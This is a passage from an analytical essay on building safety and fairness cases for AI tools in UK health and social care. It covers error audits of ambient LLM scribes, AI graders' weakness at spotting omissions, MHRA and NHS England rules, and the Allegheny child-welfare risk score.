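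Liability may make staff more careful. Dratsch suggested in an interview with the radiology society RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias. Lawton and colleagues expect that many clinicians who face blame for software they cannot understand will turn it off. Both could be true of different people, but there is little evidence. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review from November 2026, found no study that evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

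Lawton and colleagues would prefer software that predicts the effects of each treatment option and leaves the recommendation to the clinician and patient. Clinicians would then have a more familiar role and could more fairly be held responsible, though wrong predictions could still mislead them. Lawton and colleagues also want product liability law to cover software. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also favours shared responsibility. HSSIB, the health service's safety investigator, welcomed this approach in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

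For the care home, sharing responsibility means assigning each part of the claim about staff to someone who can act on it. The maker can design alerts that carers understand. The company can set the number of carers on night shifts and tell them in writing that they may call a doctor without an alert. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, published in 2026, recommends that nurses be able to override AI and raise concerns without fear of repercussions, and that they not be held solely accountable for its limitations. NHS Resolution's schemes cover NHS services, so a private care company would need to ask its insurer whether it covers harm from a deterioration that both the tool and the carer missed.

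## Tools built on large language models

The care-home tool either raises an alert or does not, so its maker can compare each result with what happened to the resident. A tool built on a large language model writes text, and nobody can list all its possible outputs. Suppose the GP who visits the home uses an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Two good GPs would write different notes about the same resident, and both could be correct, so somebody has to judge each draft against the conversation.

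Clinicians' notes are a poor standard for judging the notes that AI scribes write. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections of consultations with the transcripts. Every note had at least one important discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A scribe judged against these notes would not be penalised for leaving out an allergy that the clinician had also left out.

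The text also depends on the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, a 2026 study, found that prompt design was crucial to the quality of notes, and that different language models gave different results with the same prompt. Some scribes let users edit the template for a note, so a GP practice can change part of the prompt. The scribe's maker may also build on another company's model, which that company can change. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, could not obtain a version identifier for any of the three commercial scribes they audited, so a safety case for one of those products could not include the version in its context.

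### From types of error to safety claims

A hazard analysis can start from a list of error types, or taxonomy. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) divides errors into four types of hallucination, which are statements that the conversation does not support, and three types of omission. The examples below are invented.

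| Type of error | Example from the GP's visit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: a statement with no basis | "Chest clear", though the GP did not examine the chest | The next doctor rules out pneumonia |
| Negation: the note denies a relevant fact | "No allergies", though the resident's daughter mentioned penicillin | The resident receives penicillin |
| Causality: the note supplies a cause that nobody gave | It blames a fall on a blood pressure drug | A doctor stops a drug the resident needs |
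| Contextual: the note mixes unrelated topics | The daughter's diabetes appears as the resident's | Needless tests or treatment |
| Omission of a current problem | New chest pain is missing | Nobody follows it up |
| Omission of history | The penicillin allergy is missing | The resident receives penicillin |
| Omission of information or plan | A repeat blood test is missing | A side effect goes unnoticed |

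Two of these errors lead to the same harm, so a requirement should cover both. It might read: "If anyone mentions a drug allergy, the draft note shall record it correctly in at least 99% of consultations." To support this with 95% confidence, the maker would need to test the scribe on 299 consultations in which someone mentions an allergy and find no failures. Testing it on 300 ordinary consultations would provide far too few of these. If only 30 mentioned an allergy and the scribe recorded all 30 correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be 9.5%.

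### 450 notes and 18 experiments

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultations, which produced 450 pairs of transcript and note. Most of the consultations came from PriMock57, a collection of recorded mock consultations between real clinicians and actors playing patients. A 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each pair for sentences in the note that the transcript didn't support, and for clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note. In total, the notes contained 12,999 sentences and the transcripts 49,590. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

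The doctors marked 191 note sentences (1.47%) as hallucinations and 1,712 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omissions. Fabrications accounted for 43% of the hallucinations and negations for about 30%. Of these errors, 84 hallucinations (44%) and 286 omissions (17%) were "major", meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

The percentages look small because they are per sentence. The same counts amount to one major hallucination for every five or six notes and about two major omissions for every three notes. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a safety case that concentrated on hallucinations would neglect most of the major errors.

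The team then placed the major errors on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood and consequence. "Very low" likelihood meant that an error occurred in fewer than 1% of notes, and "medium" meant 10–60%. Each experiment had only 25 notes, too few for this scale. Even if an error never appeared in 25 notes, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 11%, within the "medium" band.

Changes to the prompt had large effects. The table gives the number of errors per 25 notes.

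| Comparison | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding style rules, such as always stating whether the patient has drug allergies | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note, compared with a structured prompt | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Improving the headings and writing rules for notes in a fixed data format | 4 → 3 (including minor ones) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

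The second change made the notes much worse, even though it sounds like a precaution. The study's most useful lesson for a safety case is that a maker has to repeat the test after changing the prompt, even when the change seems sensible.

The low error counts of the best prompts are weaker evidence because PriMock57 contains only 57 consultations, so the team used many of them repeatedly, and it improved the prompts in response to earlier results. A maker would need to test the chosen prompt on new consultations. The overall rates of 1.47% and 3.45% combine results from good and bad prompts, and include one experiment in which clinicians apparently wrote the notes themselves, so they do not describe any one product.

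Asgari and colleagues also report that their best prompts produced fewer errors than clinicians make, but the figures for clinicians came from a different study. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the AI-generated notes. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used the first prompts they tested.

### Scribes in 2026

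*One note in three* (Fox and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed test of scribes on the market. It examined 565 notes that three commercial products had written about the same 142 consultations. Of these consultations, 57 were recorded British primary care consultations with actors as patients, 45 were American outpatient visits and 40 were scenarios that the researchers wrote. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, with a third to break ties, and 618 findings survived. After allowing for duplicates, the researchers estimate that these represent about 265 separate errors.

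At least one verified error appeared in 31.3% of notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). For the British consultations, which are the most relevant to an English GP, the figure was 43.4%. Many errors concerned allergies and medicines. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, and two recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly taken it back. The researchers gave the products no patient records. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a record might have prevented, the overall figure is 24.8%.

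A doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21 verified errors in a blind review, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample, which suggests that the errors are real. The count is probably too low, because the team's doctor judged nine findings that the AI reviewers had rejected and considered all nine genuine errors.

The measured error rate depends at least as much on the standard of review as on the scribe. On a subset of the candidate errors, the AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in that subset contained an error. Fox and colleagues describe a company's comparison of its own scribe with clinicians that shows a similar effect. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. A safety case that quotes an error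 rate therefore has to include the reviewers' instructions.

For scribes now on sale, Fox and colleagues' figures supersede the rates of 1.47% and 3.45%, which came from a model more than three years old. Comparing the two sets of figures does not show whether scribes have improved, because one study counted sentences and the other counted notes. Omissions made up 54–86% of all errors in older audits but 23% in the 2026 study. This casts doubt on the older audits, though the 2026 study's researchers think differences in counting could explain the gap.

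Evidence from real clinics is more limited. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports a pilot in which 31 American physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. Omissions were the most common problem and affected 18% of the assessed notes, close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found. The physicians assessed drafts about their own patients, so they could have missed omissions of details they had forgotten.

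An average error rate also doesn't show how much individual errors differ. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a 2026 test on simulated medication histories, a scribe that used video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or 2%. Nine of the 46 were wrong dates of birth. In another, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic's report on its scribe, gives examples from Dutch consultations. The scribe wrote the Dutch for "plant care" instead of pantoprazole, a stomach drug, and it wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had only described past cancer treatment. The second error is harder to notice because it looks like an ordinary line in a note.

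Models that advise on treatment can make many more errors. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke care, reports an average hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5% for single models. When several AI agents worked through each case together, the rates fell to 20.6% and 24.5%. The improvement is worthwhile, but at these rates it would be hard to call either version acceptably safe without strong evidence that doctors catch the errors.

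Safety analysis is still rare in this field. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, of which only one analysed risks to patients and only two tested the model on data from another institution.

### AI graders as evidence

Paying clinicians to check thousands of notes is expensive, so developers increasingly use a second language model to read each transcript and draft note and report any errors it finds. A safety case can use this model's results only if someone has measured how well it finds each type of error.

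Overall agreement with clinicians is a poor measure of a grader because most sentences are correct. A grader that approved every sentence would have agreed with Asgari and colleagues' doctors on 98.5% of the note sentences and found none of the 191 hallucinations. One of the better published results, which Fox and colleagues attribute to Chung and colleagues (2026), is 93.2% agreement on the statements in AI-written hospital summaries. The grader had the patient's record to check them against. This result supports a claim that the grader can usually tell whether a statement matches the record, but not a claim that the summaries are complete.

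Fox and colleagues tested that second ability in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made 500 pairs of notes in which one version had a single known error, and tried eight grader designs. The graders scored the flawed note below the correct one 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50–63% when it was an omission. Guessing would achieve 50%. When graders saw one note at a time, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes. The researchers suggest that graders struggle with omissions because a missing fact leaves no text to examine.

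Rewording the question or taking a vote among graders did not solve the problem. It helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones, so it is still far too weak to be the only safeguard. Asgari and colleagues found that a similar step made GPT-4 write worse notes, so a method that helps with checking may not help with writing.

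An imperfect grader can still help to estimate how common omissions are, if its own error rates are known. Suppose that a grader with those rates flags 10% of a practice's notes. If *r* is the proportion of notes with an omission, then

0.369*r* + 0.062(1 − *r*) = 0.10, so *r* is about 12%.

The estimate of *r* is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 4% instead of 6.2%, *r* is 18%, and if it is 8%, *r* is 7%. Fox and colleagues found that thresholds set on their test notes did not carry over to notes from real products. To use such an estimate, a maker would therefore need to have clinicians label a sample of its own scribe's notes and include the uncertainty from that sample in the bound.

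AI graders can also judge severity, but they need precise instructions. When two advanced models graded the importance of the same details without a written standard, their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Another pair that followed a written standard reached 0.66. Two clinicians later graded 32 errors between them, giving the same grade as the AI graders in 25 cases and differing by one grade in the other seven.

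### The developer's case and the hospital's case

The company that develops a language model may write its own safety case. Habli and colleagues' BIG argument includes a pattern for one, with the top claim that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes". For each dangerous capability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, the developer argues either that the model is not capable enough to cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. These controls include training the model to behave in a trustworthy way and having other AI systems oversee it. The evidence comes from capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

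A hospital's safety case for an AI scribe covers different risks and uses from a developer's safety case for a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a developer's case in which the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A model could meet that target and still omit allergies from every note. The developer also has to consider open-ended use by anyone with an account, whereas the hospital has to consider a few kinds of consultation, its own patients and its own template.

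The developer's safety case and the hospital's can also become outdated at different times. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer allows a margin for later improvements to the model, including some further training, and writes a new case only when the improvements exceed that margin. A much smaller update could change how the model summarises a list of medicines, so the hospital's test results would no longer apply even though the developer's case remained valid.

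Habli and colleagues' solution is to link the arguments. A claim about a tool for one purpose can rest partly on claims about the general model, but the system argument above it still has to address the hazards of the particular setting. If the scribe also retrieves facts from the patient's record, the argument about the specific tool has to justify that step. The structure is sensible, though none of their clinical examples involves a language model. In practice, the most useful things a hospital could get from the general model's developer are a version number, notice of changes and test results on similar tasks. A hospital usually buys from the scribe's maker, which would have to obtain these and pass them on.

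### When a voice tool is a medical device

NHS England published its first guidance on ambient scribes in April 2025. In it, NHS England told organisations to assign a clinical safety officer and complete the documents that DCB0160 requires, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). When the NHS invited suppliers to join a national registry that October, it required them to have registered their products as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class.

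That changed on 29 July 2026, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Under this guidance, a voice tool is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The MHRA judges that purpose from the instructions, labels and advertising. The guidance gives nine examples, including these.

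| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a transcript or summary for a clinician to check | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the conversation and the patient's record | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Does exactly what the first product does, but the maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Adds "insights" that suggest diagnoses, with a warning not to rely on them | Yes |
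| Orders follow-up tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |

The first and fourth products are identical and would make the same errors, so device status is a poor guide to how dangerous a scribe is. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* makes a similar objection, arguing that a summary always involves a judgement about what matters and that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. techUK, the industry's trade association, welcomes the clarity of the guidance in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

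The college is right about summaries, since leaving out a symptom can influence a diagnosis as much as a bad suggestion can. But the old rule offered limited protection, because makers declare Class I status themselves. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission found this led to a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits to patients. The greater loss is probably oversight after a sale, because device law requires makers to monitor their products and report serious incidents to the MHRA, but places no such duty on makers of scribes that are not classed as medical devices.

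### The case for a scribe that is not a device

The MHRA's guidance does not cover the safety of tools outside device law, and refers users in England to NHS England. The third version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, published the same day, says safety requirements apply to every digital product in the NHS, whether or not it is a device. The supplier must complete the DCB0129 documents. The organisation using the scribe must produce its own safety case, hazard log and monitoring framework under DCB0160. A pilot may last up to four months and does not exempt the supplier from these rules.

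NHS England names several hazards to consider, such as an AI scribe recording a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, or performing poorly with some accents. It also tells organisations to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. But it sets no maximum error rate, and in July 2026 it was still preparing template hazard logs and safety cases. Its supplier registry does not make up for this, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

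For the GP's visits to the care home, the safety case might begin as follows.

- Top claim: the scribe is acceptably safe for drafting notes of the GP's visits to this home.
  - Context: one named product, model version and template; consultations in English; no suggested diagnoses or treatments.
  - Claim 1: few drafts contain an error that could change a resident's care.
    - Evidence: clinicians' comparison of drafts with recordings, with a separate upper bound for each serious type of error; results for residents with unclear speech.
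  - Claim 2: the GP corrects most of the serious errors that remain.
    - Evidence: a test in which the GP reviews drafts with planted errors, including omissions.
  - Claim 3: the scribe keeps to its stated purpose.
    - Evidence: attempts to make it suggest a diagnosis, both directly and through edited templates.
  - Claim 4: the practice learns of incidents and of changes to the product.
    - Evidence: contract terms that require the supplier to report both, and a plan to repeat the tests after a change.

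Claim 3 is necessary because a language model can do things its maker never intended. NHS England warns that users may accidentally prompt a scribe to go beyond its purpose, and requires suppliers to build in safeguards. Claim 4 would replace some of the duties that device law no longer imposes. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, tells boards to secure contractual rights to audit the supplier and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

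The evidence for Claim 1 depends on a decision about data protection. Reviewers cannot reliably find an omission by reading the note alone, so they need the recording or an accurate transcript. If the supplier deletes both as soon as the GP signs the note, the practice cannot measure how often the scribe leaves out an allergy. The practice could ask a sample of residents, or whoever can lawfully decide for them, to let it keep recordings long enough for an audit. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the safety case should state how many refused.

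## Social care tools and claims about fairness

Social workers use much the same transcription software as the GP, and some child-welfare agencies use risk scores that resemble the care-home alert, but the harms are different. A wrong score can lead an agency to open a child-protection inquiry into a family that has done nothing wrong. A disabled man can lose a carer's visits if a summary leaves out his falls. A false sentence in a child's file may stay there for decades and influence people who never met the child.

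These harms are hard to count. A care-home alert proves right or wrong within 24 hours, but a child welfare outcome may take years to appear and is usually another official decision, such as a court order. If officials have treated one group of families more harshly than others, the records will make that group look more dangerous.

Many care providers are also small. The simplest test of the 5% limit requires 59 deteriorations. At the invented care company's rate of about 20 per home each year, the owner of a single home would need about three years to record that many. Like the GP's scribe, many social care tools fall outside device law, so a safety case may be the only document in which anyone has to argue that they are safe.

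### A risk score for neglect referrals

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains how it works. The model uses birth records and data from child protection, the courts, the jail and other county systems to score each child in the household. The call screener sees only the highest score, on a scale from 1 to 20. If it is above 17 and a child in the household is 16 or younger, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse, so the score affects only the remaining referrals, most of which allege neglect.

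Allegheny County's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model predicts whether a court will remove the child from home in that time if the county investigates. A safety case could not treat these as the same, because a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home and may never hear of a child who is in danger. Race is not an input to the model, but the model could still learn from racially biased removals. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a study in Michigan, where calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

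The top claim of a safety case might be: "When screeners in this county use the score to decide on neglect referrals, they leave few children in danger and investigate few families needlessly, and neither harm falls unfairly on one group." The best evidence comes from Rittenhouse and colleagues' analysis of 79,725 referrals between 2010 and 2019. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. The table shows two kinds of error as a share of all neglect referrals.

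| Error | White children, before → after | Black children, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but a child removed within six months | 1.5% → 1.2% | 3.0% → 2.7% |
| Investigation, but no child removed within six months | 37.0% → 35.6% | 42.8% → 41.2% |

Both errors became less common for both groups, which supports the first half of the claim. Needless investigations did not fall in the same way among referrals that the county always investigates, so a general trend is unlikely to explain that improvement. But the gaps between the groups hardly changed. The gap in missed removals was 1.5 percentage points before and after, and the gap in needless investigations fell only from 5.8 points to 5.6. The figures also count a decision as correct if the child was in danger but nobody reported the child again.

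The evidence on who gets investigated is more favourable. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about a Black child, and this gap fell by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest among high-risk referrals, where it lasted, but the overall gap widened again in later years. The gap in removals within three months roughly halved, although the more careful of the two comparisons was significant only at the 10% level. An earlier summary, Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), reported suggestive evidence that the gap in removals had disappeared.

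A racial gap can narrow without helping anyone. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found that racial disparities in opened cases fell because the county opened more cases on white children. NCCPR (2019), an American group that campaigns against needlessly removing children from their families, objected strongly to this. In the 2026 figures for the earlier decision, whether to investigate, the share of referrals investigated fell by about four percentage points for Black children and by less than one for white children. The objection therefore has force for opened cases but not, on these figures, for investigations.

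All these results come from screeners using the score. Medical Xpress (2022) reported an estimate that the tool acting alone would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children, compared with about half of other children. Screeners also seem to have caught some of the tool's mistakes, since they followed it less often during a fault that produced incorrect scores. But most of the incorrect scores were close to the correct ones, so the fault was a weak test of whether screeners notice errors. Rittenhouse and colleagues think that the default investigation rule accounts for much of the improvement in equity, and warn other agencies not to assume they would get the same results. An agency that bought the software without that rule could not rely on Allegheny's evidence.

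A randomised trial by Grimon and Mills provides stronger evidence that such scores can prevent harm. Giving child-protection workers a risk score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. This is a much better outcome measure than removal, which the agency itself decides. However, only 4% of the children in that system were Black, so the trial is a weak basis for claims about racial fairness elsewhere.

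### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

The claim that neither harm "falls unfairly on one group" needs a definition of fairness, and the obvious definitions conflict. Suppose a score flags some families as high-risk in two groups, A and B, of 1,000 families each. In both groups, a court later removes a child from 30% of the flagged families and 5% of the others. The score is equally well calibrated for both groups, because a flag means the same thing in each, but removals are more common in group B.

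| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a later removal | 100 | 150 |
| Families flagged | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged families with a later removal | 60 | 120 |
| Removals the score missed | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Families flagged needlessly | 140 of 900 (16%) | 280 of 850 (33%) |

Among families that would never have had a child removed, those in group B are twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A. The score also misses twice as large a share of removals in group A as in group B.

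The agency could change the rule for group B so that its error rates matched group A's. It would then flag 90 of the 150 families with a later removal and about 132 of the other 850. A flag would be right 41% of the time in group B and 30% of the time in group A, so a screener would need to know a family's group to interpret a flag.

No cleverer model can avoid this conflict unless it makes perfect predictions. If *p* is the proportion of families with a later removal, *v* the proportion of flags that are right, and *m* the proportion of removals that the score misses, then

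proportion flagged needlessly = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *p*, the left-hand side must differ between them. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who later co-wrote a paper on the Allegheny tool, published this result in 2017.

The safety case therefore needs one definition of fairness and a justification for choosing it. Equal calibration makes most sense when a person weighs the score against other information, because a given score should mean the same for every family. When a flag triggers an investigation by default, as a high score does in Allegheny, the argument is stronger for equalising the proportion of families in each group who face one needlessly. Somebody also has to decide how many needless investigations are acceptable to find one child in time, and developers have no special authority to make that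 decision.

Neither definition helps if the recorded outcome is biased. Suppose that 50 of group B's 150 removals were unjustified. Children in the two groups would then be in equal danger, but the score would flag twice as many families in group B because of a difference that officials had created, and it would still look perfectly calibrated. The argument needs a separate claim that the recorded outcome means the same in both groups, supported by evidence from outside the agency, such as hospital records. Claims about small groups also need their own confidence bounds, which will often be wide.

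### AI notes in social work

There is less evidence about AI note tools, even though far more UK councils use them. Magic Notes, made by Beam, records a conversation and drafts a transcript, a summary and suggested actions. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reported that 85 councils were using it by early 2025. The top claim in a safety case for Magic Notes might be that the records social workers make with it are accurate and complete enough for decisions about a person's care, whoever that person is.

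| Smaller claim | Evidence that exists | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Few drafts contain a serious error | Staff ratings; one council's figure for transcript accuracy | Error rates for summaries, checked against recordings |
| Social workers correct most serious errors | Interviews showing that checks vary widely | A test with planted errors and omissions |
| Drafts are equally good for different groups | A test of four language models on swapped genders | The same test on the product in use, and tests by accent, language and disability |
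| The tool does not harm the conversation | Reports that staff feel more present | The views of the people they record, including children |

Beam commissioned two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to carry out the evaluation that Community Care describes. It covered 91 staff in three English councils in 2024, who gave the tool an average rating of 4.26 out of 5. Some of the 11 staff interviewed said that summaries contained assumptions, or details that nobody had discussed, but Community Care's account includes no error rate. In Swindon, the average time for follow-up notes fell from four hours to an hour and a half, and the assessment conversation itself fell from 90 minutes to 35. A safety case should treat the shorter conversation as a possible hazard, though the council may count it as a saving, because it gives people less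 chance to mention what they need.

The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* reports transcript accuracy of more than 96%, against a target of 85%. If accuracy is measured per word, the transcript of a 35-minute conversation of about 4,500 words could contain up to 180 errors. Most would not matter, but an error in a word such as "not" could reverse the meaning of a sentence. The figure also covers only the transcript, and colleagues and courts are more likely to read the summary.

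The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, published a more critical study in February 2026. Its researcher Oliver Bruff presented the findings in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The team carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland who had used such tools. One social worker found and removed a draft's description of signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned. Others found wrong names, or language about children that one called "horrific".

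Some social workers read every line of a draft, and a few of these saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors. Nobody reported leaving errors in their own records, but some had seen possible AI errors in their colleagues' work. This is good evidence that the hazards are real and that "the social worker checks the draft" can mean very different controls, but it doesn't show how common the errors are. Bruff said nobody knows, because each council evaluates its own tool and most focus on time saved. The institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

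Two sensible precautions described in the webinar also conflict. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said that managers there check that records are personal to the family and do not look as though AI wrote them. Bruff wanted courts and other decision-makers to be able to tell when AI had helped to write a record. A manager who edits out the signs of AI may improve the style of a false statement and make it harder to question. Labelling the record would solve this if the label stays attached when someone copies the text into another system.

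Omissions can also be unfair. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of 617 descriptions of older people's needs from a London council's records. Four language models then summarised both versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma mentioned physical health about 5% more often for men and mental health about 8% more often. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman, whose record was otherwise identical, had "subsequent health complications". A manager who read only the summaries might give the man more help.

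Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found 18 instances of a model inventing one, out of nearly 1.6 million opportunities, a figure that multiplies the number of summaries by the number of terms. Counted by summary, the rate is about one in 1,600, which is still low but excludes every other kind of invention. The differences between men and women came mainly from what Gemma left out. The study did not test whether anyone received less care as a result, and both models date from 2024, so its figures do not describe current products. Its method is more useful than its figures, because a council could swap genders in its own records and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

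The government plans something similar for a new council transcription tool. MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) promises continuous automated checks for accuracy, summary quality and bias. If AI graders run these checks, they may overlook omissions like those that revealed Gemma's bias.

People who receive care may accept such tools under certain conditions. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,127 carers in England read about a needs assessment. In the webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York said that attitudes were much worse when the description did not mention anyone checking the AI's summary. When the description included a check, carers rated the process higher than manual notes for transparency, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. The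 experiment supports a claim that human review matters to people, but it does not show that the review works.

### From safety to ethics

Many of these questions do not fit under a claim that a tool is acceptably safe. Zoe Porter and colleagues at the University of York therefore developed an argument pattern based on ethical principles, which became the model for the ethics argument at the top of York's BIG structure. The pattern adapts four principles from medical ethics. Its top claim, based on justice, is that the benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone the system affects. Separate arguments support this claim by showing that the benefits are real, the risks are tolerable and people keep enough control over their lives. A further principle, transparency, supports the others because people can judge the distribution only if they can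 see it.

Applying the pattern to the Allegheny score brings in considerations that error rates don't measure. Children whom the county finds in time benefit most, while parents bear much of the burden of needless investigations. Families cannot opt out. The system holds more data on families who have had more contact with county services, and may hold very little on a wealthy family that pays for private treatment. The score's safety case would become one part of this larger argument, as evidence that the risks are tolerable.

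The Alan Turing Institute's method, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, grew out of Burr and Leslie's earlier work. In *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) use the usual structure of claims and evidence, but the top claim can be about any ethical goal, such as fairness or explainability. They provide open-source software for building the arguments and want the people affected to be able to question those arguments. Porter and Habli contributed to the report, so this approach is not independent of theirs.

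The report illustrates the method with two case studies on fairness and health equity. One is a tool that helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The other is CemrgApp, a platform for analysing heart images. For the diabetes tool, a fairness argument would have to cover more than equal accuracy. If patients in poorer areas have fewer blood pressure readings on record, for example, the team would need to show how it had dealt with the gap, and whether those patients could get the treatment that a prediction might lead to. Burr and colleagues use the cases to show how to build an argument, and do not test whether patients are treated more fairly as a result.

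### Can a fairness argument justify the wrong tool?

Some critics think such arguments could do more harm as they become more persuasive. A fairness argument usually starts with a tool that somebody already wants to use and addresses whether its burdens fall evenly, so a score that was equally inaccurate for every group could pass. The definition of fairness, the outcome to predict and the threshold for a default investigation would all look like technical settings. *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the Allegheny tool, examines how such design choices can act as policy decisions. A county that presents these choices in a long diagram few parents could follow may gain approval for a policy that nobody debated.

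Supporters can reply that the agency makes these choices anyway, and that writing them down gives critics something specific to challenge. They can also point out that screeners' decisions showed racial disparities before the agency used the tool, so rejecting it would not produce a fair system. Rittenhouse and colleagues take this view and regard human decision-making as the relevant comparison.

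The reply is right about openness but considers too few alternatives. A county that wants fewer children in danger could also spend the money on more screeners, or on practical help for poor families. The justice claim in Porter's pattern allows such comparisons, but an author can easily omit them. A fairness case deserves more trust if it compares the tool with at least one alternative that uses no score, and if its authors say in advance what result would lead them to abandon the tool. If no result could, the case has little value beyond publicity. Oregon stopped using a child-welfare algorithm, and California dropped plans for one, after concerns about racial equity. Members of affected families should be able to challenge the fairness case before the agency signs a contract.

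### DCB0160 and the word "clinical"

In England, the DCB0160 standard could already require some of this work, but it applies only to providers of adult social care, not to children's social care. It therefore covers a care home that buys the alert tool, but not a council team that uses a risk score or note tool in child protection. A council that used the same product in both services would have to write a safety case only for its use in adult care.

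Even in adult care, it is unclear how many organisations follow the standard. NHS England consulted on changes to it and to DCB0129 in 2026. The questionnaire, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, gives no compliance figures for social care. It says that social care had its own difficulties, and that focus groups consistently found that compliance varied. It asks how the guidance could help small organisations with limited resources, and whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements.

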